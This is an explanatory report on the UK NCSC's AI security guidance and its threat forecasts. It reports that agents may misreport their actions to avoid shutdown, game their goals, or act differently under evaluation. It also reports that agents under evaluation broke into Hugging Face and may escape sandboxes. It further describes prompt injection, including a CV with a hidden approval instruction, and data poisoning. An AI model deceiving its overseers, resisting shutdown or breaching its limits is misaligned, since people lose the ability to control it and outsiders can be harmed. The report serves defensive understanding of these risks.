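# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on secure AI development

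## The NCSC and the ways an AI system can be attacked

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the United Kingdom's technical authority for cyber security and part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. The government formed it in 2016 from several older bodies. According to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, these included GCHQ's information assurance arm, a national incident response team and a unit that wrote threat assessments for government departments. The NCSC publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps organisations recover from attacks.

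The NCSC's work on artificial intelligence covers how to protect AI systems from attackers and what attackers can do with AI. For example, a stranger might talk a bank's customer-service chatbot into revealing account details. Criminals might also use AI to find holes in the bank's ordinary servers, which is a risk even if the bank uses no AI. The NCSC and its partners have issued guidelines, a code of practice and a European standard on protecting AI systems. The NCSC also publishes forecasts about attackers' use of AI. Its analysts base these forecasts, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

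Attackers who use AI as a tool mostly exploit old weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that incidents may soon rise sharply "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale. AI systems themselves, however, have some weaknesses that ordinary software does not share.

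### Powers, and the lack of them

The NCSC cannot fine a company, order it to fix a flaw or take a product off the market. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Horne told MPs that "we do not have any powers" and that this was a strength. Companies share information with the NCSC because it is not a regulator. One telecoms chief executive had told Horne that the same conversation with a regulator would be much less open and would have two lawyers in the room. Horne later qualified this, saying that the NCSC, as part of GCHQ, can use powers under intelligence law to find out what adversaries are doing. Those powers do not give it authority over the firms that build AI.

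The NCSC has some legal duties under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which cover operators of essential services such as energy and water. According to the ICO, the NCSC monitors incidents, issues warnings and gives technical support, while each sector's regulators enforce the rules.

At the hearing, the MP Alison Griffiths asked whether leaving enforcement to sector regulators weakens accountability. She cited a finding by the law firm Linklaters that none of the 99 cyber incidents reported up to 2024 had led regulators to sanction a firm for breaching cyber rules. Horne agreed that regulation had focused too much on data and too little on keeping services running, but he defended the sector-based model. A water company's regulator sets its prices, which determine how much it can invest, so a separate cyber regulator could demand spending that the price regulator had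 ruled out. Horne said the big banks had greatly improved their security over a decade under their own regulator, with NCSC support. This is a fair argument against a separate cyber regulator, but a weaker one for relying on advice alone, because the banks also had a regulator with real powers, and AI developers as a group have no single regulator of that kind.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would expand the information the NCSC receives more than its power to give orders. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, expects that organisations covered by the Bill will have to report harmful incidents to their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72. Ministers would also gain a power to direct certain regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and Ofgem for energy. In the UK government's hypothetical example,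 the NCSC's role is to assess that the threat has risen after a hostile state invades a partner country. In autumn 2026 the Bill was in the House of Lords, and NCC Group (2026), a security company, thought it likely to become law in early 2027.

### Who does what

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for policy. It leads on the NIS Regulations and coordinates the regulators that apply them, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's guide to the rules. It also published the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The NCSC worked on the Code and, according to DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025), was to collaborate closely in turning it into an international standard. The NCSC does not make policy, but The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* described it as "increasingly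 exasperated" and publicly calling for ministers to pay more attention to cyber security after years of delay over new laws.

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside DSIT. Its staff test leading AI systems before and after release and, according to a UK government factsheet, pass their findings to the developers so they can strengthen their safeguards. The institute does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye reports, so, like the NCSC, it cannot stop a release.

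ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association based in the south of France. Its technical committees write standards for use in many countries. DSIT took the Code to ETSI to give it a wider reach than a British document would have.

Events on 1 December 2026 illustrate how the British bodies work together. The AI Security Institute had found that two AI models could solve the hardest hacking test it had built. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) turned the result into non-binding advice the same day. According to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), organisations should reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

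### Why ordinary software security is not enough

An AI system runs on servers, and people log in to it with passwords, so all the usual precautions still apply. But in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, written for the NCSC in November 2023, Claire W warned that AI systems also have novel vulnerabilities, which their makers need to consider alongside the standard threats.

Some ways of attacking an AI system arise from how it is built. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a defender can read the code and correct the faulty line. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, explained in *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House* (2023) that a machine learning system derives its own rules from patterns in data. Even the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fully know what happens inside them. Because a machine learning system's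 behaviour depends on data as much as on code, someone who can alter the data can change the behaviour without touching the program.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. An attacker might add mislabelled pictures to the training data of a road-sign reader so that it misreads one particular sign but handles all the others correctly. A line-by-line review of the program's code would not reveal the fault.

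Language models have a further weakness, which the NCSC explains by comparing it with an older one called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type something that the database treats as a command. Programmers can fully prevent this with a parameterised query, which marks the visitor's text as data so that the database never executes it, whatever it contains.

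No such fix exists for language models. In December 2025, David C, an NCSC technical director, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives the developer's instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text, divided into small pieces called tokens. It predicts the most likely next token from everything so far, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from any that appear in the material.

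Prompt injection exploits this. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct from indirect forms. In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the chat. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, email or other document that the model will read later. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system submits a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the recruiter sees only the model's recommendation.

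Developers can defend against prompt injection by screening for suspicious text, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking outside material as data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording a request. In an earlier post on building products with language models, the NCSC warned that the problem might be inherent in the technology.

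David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", which in security means a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges for them. He argues that a language model, unlike an ordinary confused deputy, will always be open to this manipulation. Developers should therefore put fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do, and a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

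Prompt injection matters more as companies give models tools. An injected instruction can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an AI agent with access to a mailbox or a payment system send messages or move money. In 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US jointly urged caution in adopting such agents. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, they warned that agents can interpret instructions in unexpected ways and that it may be hard to tell afterwards what went wrong.

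### Attacks that take information out

Poisoning and injection change what a system does. Other attackers want what is inside it.

ETSI defines model inversion as an attack in which someone infers sensitive information about the training data by analysing the model's outputs. For example, an attacker might use a face-recognition model's outputs to reconstruct a likeness of someone whose photographs were in the training data.

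Membership inference has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can still cause harm. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, proof that a named person's record was in the data would reveal that the person has HIV.

An attacker can steal a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that together largely determine how the model behaves. An intruder who copies the file containing them can run the model elsewhere, without the monitoring and usage limits its maker imposed. Ordinary security provides most of the protection, because the thief has to reach that file. Weight theft bears on both of the NCSC's questions, since failing to protect a capable model can give attackers a new tool.

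Information can leak without an attacker. Cameron mentioned staff who expose their employer's secrets by putting confidential material into prompts.

### Secure by design

Cameron made these points in a June 2023 speech at Chatham House, the London think tank, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. She mainly warned against repeating the history of the internet. In the 1990s, she recalled, people widely assumed the internet would be benign and gave little thought to building security in. Attackers still exploit some vulnerabilities from those years. With AI, she said, "We cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security into the technology", or leave individual users to carry the whole risk.

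Her alternative was "secure by design", in which the maker of a product builds in security from the outset, secures its supply chain, and takes on more of a burden that has usually fallen on the customer. The agencies behind the 2023 Guidelines adopted this as their key principle. The NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, referred to the Chatham House warning and presented the Guidelines as an effort to address it.

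Cameron told the BBC, in *AI must have better security, says top cyber official*, that the scale and complexity of the models would make security much harder to add later if developers neglected the basic principles early on. For example, a developer who discovers poisoned data after training may have to retrain the model, because nobody can reliably remove the data's effects from billions of parameters.

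Firms racing to release products have a financial reason to leave security for later, and in May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI developers would "almost certainly" put speed ahead of adequate security. Two of its senior technical staff complained more broadly that the market does not reward secure technology and that vendors face minimal pressure from regulators, as SC Media UK reported in *UK Cyber Experts Warn of Weak Market Incentives*. The NCSC can ask companies to make their products secure by design, but it cannot force them to act against these incentives.

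The history of SQL injection gives some support to Cameron's comparison with the 1990s. Researchers described the flaw in that decade. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies build language models into most of their applications. Website builders were slow to use a fix that already existed, but developers of AI products have no such fix for prompt injection. For them, secure design largely means deciding early what the model will be allowed to access.

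The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- November 2023: *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, by the NCSC, the US cyber security agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries.
- January 2024: the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the following two years.
- January 2025: the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary code published by DSIT.
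- May 2025: the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its second forecast.
- December 2025: EN 304 223, the European Standard that ETSI made from the Code.
- November 2026: *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in which the NCSC looks ahead to 2028.

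## The 2023 Guidelines for secure AI system development

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments there agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Claire W recounted that the summit stressed the secure-by-design approach to cyber security. On 27 November, the NCSC published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, about 20 pages of advice it had developed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

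### Signatories and contributors

Published counts of the signatories differ in which agencies they include. The document names the NCSC, CISA and 21 partners, a total of 23 agencies and ministries from 18 countries. The "21 other international agencies and ministries" in the NCSC's press release therefore include two American bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. Excluding all British and American bodies leaves 19, which fits the figure of "19 international partners" that also circulates. The press release lists only 22 names because it omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Every G7 country signed, as did Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, but China did not.

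A separate list names 17 organisations that contributed to the text. Eleven are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Palantir. The others are research bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute, RAND and two Stanford centres. Several of the companies are among those with the most to do under the Guidelines. Their involvement probably kept the advice practical and gave them a chance to resist anything costly. The companies are listed as contributors rather than signatories, so they did not promise to follow the advice.

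### Why the provider carries the responsibility

The guidelines mainly address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For example, a shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model and sets it up under its own brand is a provider. The guidelines cover both providers that run a model themselves and those that use one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

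The guidelines place the responsibility on providers because users usually cannot see enough of a system, or do not know enough about it, to judge its risks. A customer typing into a shop's chatbot does not know which model is behind it or what data it can reach. Providers should therefore build in protections and make the safest setting the default. Where they cannot remove a risk, they should tell the people further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the product securely.

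A firm that builds on someone else's model is in an awkward position. The agencies count it among the users who typically lack the visibility or expertise to assess the model, yet they expect it to carry out due diligence on the supplier's security. A bank might get useful answers from a large AI company, but a small retailer is unlikely to get more than the standard documentation.

### What providers should do

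The Guidelines contain 17 measures in four parts, which follow a system from design to daily operation.

The first part, secure design, starts with making staff and senior leaders aware of the threats. Before building anything, providers should then carry out threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system, how, and what would happen if a component failed. A shop planning a chatbot that can issue refunds might conclude that the worst case is a customer persuading the chatbot to pay out, and decide that an employee must approve large refunds. The agencies want providers to consider harm to users and society as well as to the firm, and to record their decisions.

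Providers should also decide whether the task needs AI. They should treat any imported model file as untrusted code and isolate it, since it can contain instructions that run when a program loads it. If the system can take actions, such as changing files, they should restrict those actions, using safeguards outside the AI component where necessary.

Choosing a model is a security decision. A model's size and structure affect how much training data it needs and how well it copes with unfamiliar inputs, and simpler models can be easier to interpret. When a simple model misclassifies an invoice, an engineer has a better chance of tracing the reason and telling an attack from an ordinary mistake. Providers should weigh this benefit against performance, check where the model and its training data came from, and consider hardening the model. One way to do this is adversarial training, which teaches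 the model to resist deliberately misleading inputs by training it on them.

In the second part, on secure development, the agencies ask providers to hold suppliers to the same standards as for other software, and to have an alternative ready for critical systems. Providers are also asked to identify and protect their assets, which include models, data, user feedback, logs and prompts. A developer's standing instructions to a model can shape a product as much as its code does. Keeping earlier versions of those instructions allows the developer to find out when someone altered them and restore the last good copy. Reports on a model's unsafe capabilities and failures also count as assets, because they would be valuable to an attacker.

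Providers should document where their data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail. They should also manage their technical debt, the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. For example, a team that releases a product without recording which data it used saves time at first but may later struggle to trace a poisoned batch. The agencies do not regard such debt as bad in itself. They expect AI teams to accumulate a lot of it because development moves fast and the field has few well-established protocols.

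The third part, secure deployment, covers the servers and the model. An attacker can steal a model directly, by copying its weights, or indirectly, by sending it many queries and using the answers to build an imitation. Access controls on the server do little to stop the second method, since the attacker may be a paying customer, so the agencies also want controls on the query interface that detect attempts to extract confidential information. Providers should compute and share a cryptographic hash of the model file as soon as training ends. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can check that they received the model the provider trained.

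Providers should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as red teaming, in which friendly testers attack the system. They should tell users about known limitations. They also need incident plans, with offline backups and staff trained for AI-related cases. They should give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Ideally, the most secure setting should be the only option.

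The fourth part covers operation and maintenance. Providers should watch for sudden or gradual changes in a model's outputs, which might indicate an intrusion or only a change in the data it receives. They should also log queries and prompts, within the limits of privacy law, and could check inputs for material designed to mislead the model. If a shop's chatbot starts approving false refunds, investigators can use the log to find the messages that caused it. The log also needs protection because it contains customers' private messages.

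A change to the data, model or prompts can alter how the system behaves, so the agencies suggest treating a major update like a new version and letting customers try it first. Finally, providers should share what they learn and let outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

### Familiar advice that binds nobody

Much of this would be familiar to any software security team. The agencies acknowledged aligning the Guidelines closely with existing practices for secure software, including the NCSC's own. Computer Weekly wrote that applying secure-by-design principles to AI should not require too difficult a "cognitive leap". The NSA (2023) advised readers to use the document in addition to general security practice. The usual precautions apply to AI systems, but repeating them leaves less room for what is specific to AI. The Guidelines mention prompt injection only once, as an example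 of an attack.

The Guidelines also impose no obligations. Alejandro Mayorkas, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a historic agreement that developers must invest in protecting customers, but the agencies use the word "suggest" for most of the contents. They supply the document "as is" and accept no liability for its use. They do "urge" providers to follow the secure-by-design principles, and the law firm Gowling WLG went further, telling its readers that providers "must continue" to follow them. Advice can gain some weight in this way, as lawyers and customers come to expect providers to follow it.

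It is also hard to test whether a provider complies. The agencies wrote the measures as descriptions of a well-run organisation, such as "You understand the value to your organisation of your AI-related assets". An auditor could not mark that as passed or failed, and the frequent use of "appropriate" lets the provider set the standard. Some items are definite enough for anyone to check, such as whether a company publishes hashes of its models, turns on automatic updates by default or charges for audit logs. A stricter document could have put more measures in that form.

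The best argument for the loose wording is that it let many governments accept the Guidelines quickly. Binding rules would have required 18 countries to agree on legal duties, penalties and inspectors at a time when AI products were changing every few months. Instead, a developer selling in Japan, Germany and Chile could get the same basic advice from all three governments. The NSA also recommended it for AI in US military and national security systems, and DSIT later drew on it for the Code of Practice. The Guidelines were a reasonable achievement as a shared starting point, but the number of signatures is not evidence that any developer changed its practices.

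Claire W promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the Guidelines regularly, and invited feedback on how organisations had implemented them. In May 2026 the NCSC and its partners still listed the 2023 document as a resource. The NCSC published its later thinking on AI systems mainly in separate documents.

### Prompt injection: from filtering to containment

The 2023 Guidelines call for "appropriate checks and sanitisation of data and inputs". Such checks only reduce the likelihood of a successful prompt injection. In a December 2025 post, David C argued that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a full fix.

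David C therefore asks developers to plan for attacks that succeed. If a model can use a company's email and payment tools, they should assume an attacker may gain direct access to those tools, and work out the worst that could happen. They should still make attacks harder. Microsoft, for example, found that marking outside material as separate from the instructions makes a model less likely to obey it. But he warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

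His advice on monitoring is also more specific than the advice in the 2023 guidelines. An attacker will probably need several attempts to find wording that works, and some of those attempts will cause failed calls to the system's tools. A developer who logs and investigates these failures may catch the attack before it succeeds.

The measures from 2023 that have lasted best do not depend on recognising an attack. They include restricting a system's actions, giving it the least access it needs and asking whether the task needs AI at all. The 2023 guidelines listed these among dozens of other suggestions and did not rank them above filtering, but David C's post does.

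### Agents that act on their own

AI agents raise a harder problem because they can cause harm without an attacker. In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in four allied countries published joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents. The joint advice's recommendations follow the same four stages as the Guidelines, but it explicitly covers risks from the agents' own behaviour.

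In one example, an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets its target in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen without an attacker hacking the agent or giving it false instructions. The agencies also warn that agents may misreport their actions to avoid being shut down, or behave differently during an evaluation.

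Other examples still involve an attacker. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of that access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The company's logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

The remedies include a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire quickly and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The system's operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should also be unable to alter their own logs. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so organisations were already exceeding these limits when the agencies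 published the advice.

The NCSC summarised the guidance in a blog post, which New Business republished. The post puts more of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys an agent. People in that organisation remain accountable for the decision to use it, the access they give it and the consequences. Before connecting it to real systems, they should name who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it. The emphasis was somewhat different in 2023, when the agencies wanted providers to relieve users of the burden. The change makes sense, because a model's maker cannot know that a customer has given an agent access to its payment system. But it also requires customers to make judgements that the agencies had earlier said many lack the expertise to make.

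In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR. The 2023 Guidelines only partly fit such a case, because most of their measures protect the provider's own system rather than outsiders whom the system might harm. Checking inputs for hostile material does not help if an agent goes wrong while carrying out an ordinary task. Evaluation before release does not prevent harm that occurs during the evaluation, and the agencies left safety tests, as distinct from security tests, outside the document's scope.

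Some of the 2023 text also applies to AI agents. The guidelines ask providers to consider what would happen if a component is compromised or "behaves unexpectedly". Limits on access and action work in either case, since a payment system can refuse an agent's request regardless of why the agent made it. But a limit that holds against a chatbot's mistakes may not hold against a capable agent that looks for ways around it.

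The NCSC addressed this difficulty on 20 August 2026, in advice issued after several incidents of unsanctioned or unintended activity by AI models. According to ICAEW, the accountancy body, the post followed an incident report by the AI Security Institute. Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that the NCSC warned organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. It advised them to run higher-risk agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and to block network connections by default where possible. Because an agent may find flaws in the sandbox, it also advised them to monitor the agent in real time and be able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its link to the model that drives it. The NCSC called the advice interim and said formal guidance would eventually replace it.

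## The NCSC's forecasts of how AI changes the cyber threat, 2024 to 2026

In its three threat assessments on AI, the NCSC tries to warn organisations roughly two years in advance. It issued its August 2026 advice on agents, by contrast, after some agents had already misbehaved.

The assessments rest partly on secret intelligence. Tech Monitor reported that when the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". The published texts give the analysts' conclusions but very little of their evidence, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning, though they can compare the forecasts with later events.

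### How to read an assessment

UK intelligence analysts express likelihood in fixed phrases. Most of their judgements do not come from numerical data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The government's guide *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the probability yardstick, which ties each phrase to a range:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
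| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Some of these phrases stand for higher probabilities than they suggest. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance. In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027, meaning a chance of between one in four and about one in three, which was high enough that companies still had reason to prepare.

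Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their information and how fast the subject is changing. They can judge something "highly likely" even when their evidence is weak. The published assessments of 2024 and 2025 give probabilities without confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which judgements the analysts thought most likely to change.

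Under the *PHIA common analytical standards*, UK intelligence analysts should also distinguish evidence from assumptions. In 2024 the NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could change its conclusions about malware and newly discovered flaws.

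### January 2024: old methods, done better

In its first assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected the benefits to vary by attacker and by stage of attack, and rated them on a scale where "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift".

| Stage of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
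|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (spreading inside a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
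| Exfiltration (stealing data) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The least skilled attackers stood to gain the most from AI, mainly by becoming better at deceiving people. Chatbots could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. AI could also summarise large amounts of data quickly, which would help a thief pick out the most valuable files.

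The NCSC's analysts expected AI to improve existing methods because harder work, such as finding new flaws, still depended on human experts. They thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if someone trained it on good examples of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough examples. Few others had the data, money and expertise for advanced uses of AI, which the analysts judged unlikely before 2025.

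Ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, often begin with a phishing message. Better phishing would therefore give more criminals a way in, and skilled groups would almost certainly sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the NCSC's press release for its 2024 Annual Review, called ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to UK organisations and cited the attack on Synnovis, an NHS supplier. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures were postponed because of an attack on an NHS supplier in June 2024.

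The NCSC headlined its January 2024 press release "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI". In the assessment itself, it made the weaker claim that criminals' use of AI was "likely" to contribute to the threat.

### May 2025: a race to fix flaws

Sixteen months later, the NCSC judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI that helps attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Its main concern had previously been AI that helps attackers deceive people.

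When a software maker discloses a flaw and issues a fix, attackers learn that every system without the fix is vulnerable. The time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC said AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It was particularly concerned about poorly protected industrial control equipment in critical infrastructure. It also said skilled attackers were highly likely to use AI to find and exploit flaws that had no fix yet.

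The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. It therefore expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with attackers and a large proportion that do not. For example, a bank might check and update its servers every day, while a small factory might rarely be able to stop its machinery for an update. The NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve.

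The later assessment also covered attacks on AI systems, which the 2024 assessment had left out. Companies were connecting AI to their data and industrial equipment, and attackers would almost certainly exploit those connections. Prompt injection and attacks through suppliers could already give an intruder access to the wider systems behind an AI tool.

The NCSC was more sceptical about full automation, which it judged unlikely up to 2027. Its analysts wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", but expected them to automate parts of their work, such as finding flaws and quickly changing malware to avoid detection. They also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

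### November 2026: looking ahead to 2028

By June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) was giving more urgent warnings. Martin quotes its alert on how AI would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The NCSC published its third assessment in November 2026 and its Annual Review on the 3rd of that month. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations. The NCSC considered China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thought it highly likely that China intended to.

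On the yardstick, "highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20% chance that the ransomware attack does not happen. The NCSC omitted that uncertainty from the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), and said the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

The analysts still expected AI to make familiar operations faster and more efficient. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the Review's chapter on AI, says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He said attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Computer Weekly reported that he said the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting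 critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem between January and May 2026.

Even so, the NCSC believed the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders run the systems under attack, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. For example, a company can block every connection from its payroll server except the few it needs, and an intruder then has to work out which ones are allowed. The government's own trials gave this view some support. Martin reported that a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS grew into a wider programme that used AI to find hundreds of potential security issues in government networks. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

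The NCSC added that this advantage "is not a given". Defenders benefit from finding a flaw only if they can do something about it. POST reports that "risky legacy" systems made up 28% of the UK public sector's IT in 2024. A hospital cannot patch old equipment if the manufacturer no longer produces fixes for it.

### Simulated attacks and the December warning

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI's capabilities more directly. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into and take over in a series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial control systems. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve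 Zero Energy* (2026).

| Results published | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; average of 16 steps |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
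| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. According to POST, the evaluation prompted DSIT and the Cabinet Office to write an open letter to business leaders.

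Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly supported them, since GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, though only half as often as the newer one.

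AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even that trend. The change from eight to 4.7 months raises a two-year forecast from an eightfold increase to roughly a 34-fold increase.

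The ranges are easier than real networks because no security team watches or responds, and the models face no penalty for setting off alarms. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the attacks were cheap. According to KBY Technologies, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was $168, and its fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

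The NCSC responded on 1 December with a post by Peter Haigh on a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC said the latest models could "possibly – perhaps likely" compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security schemes. "Possible" is not a term on the yardstick, so this wording was looser than a formal assessment would use. The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the tests did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

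Haigh's post also included a new forecast that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, would likely reach comparable ability during 2027. The NCSC considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, a period that includes its own first two assessments.

### Forecasts that held

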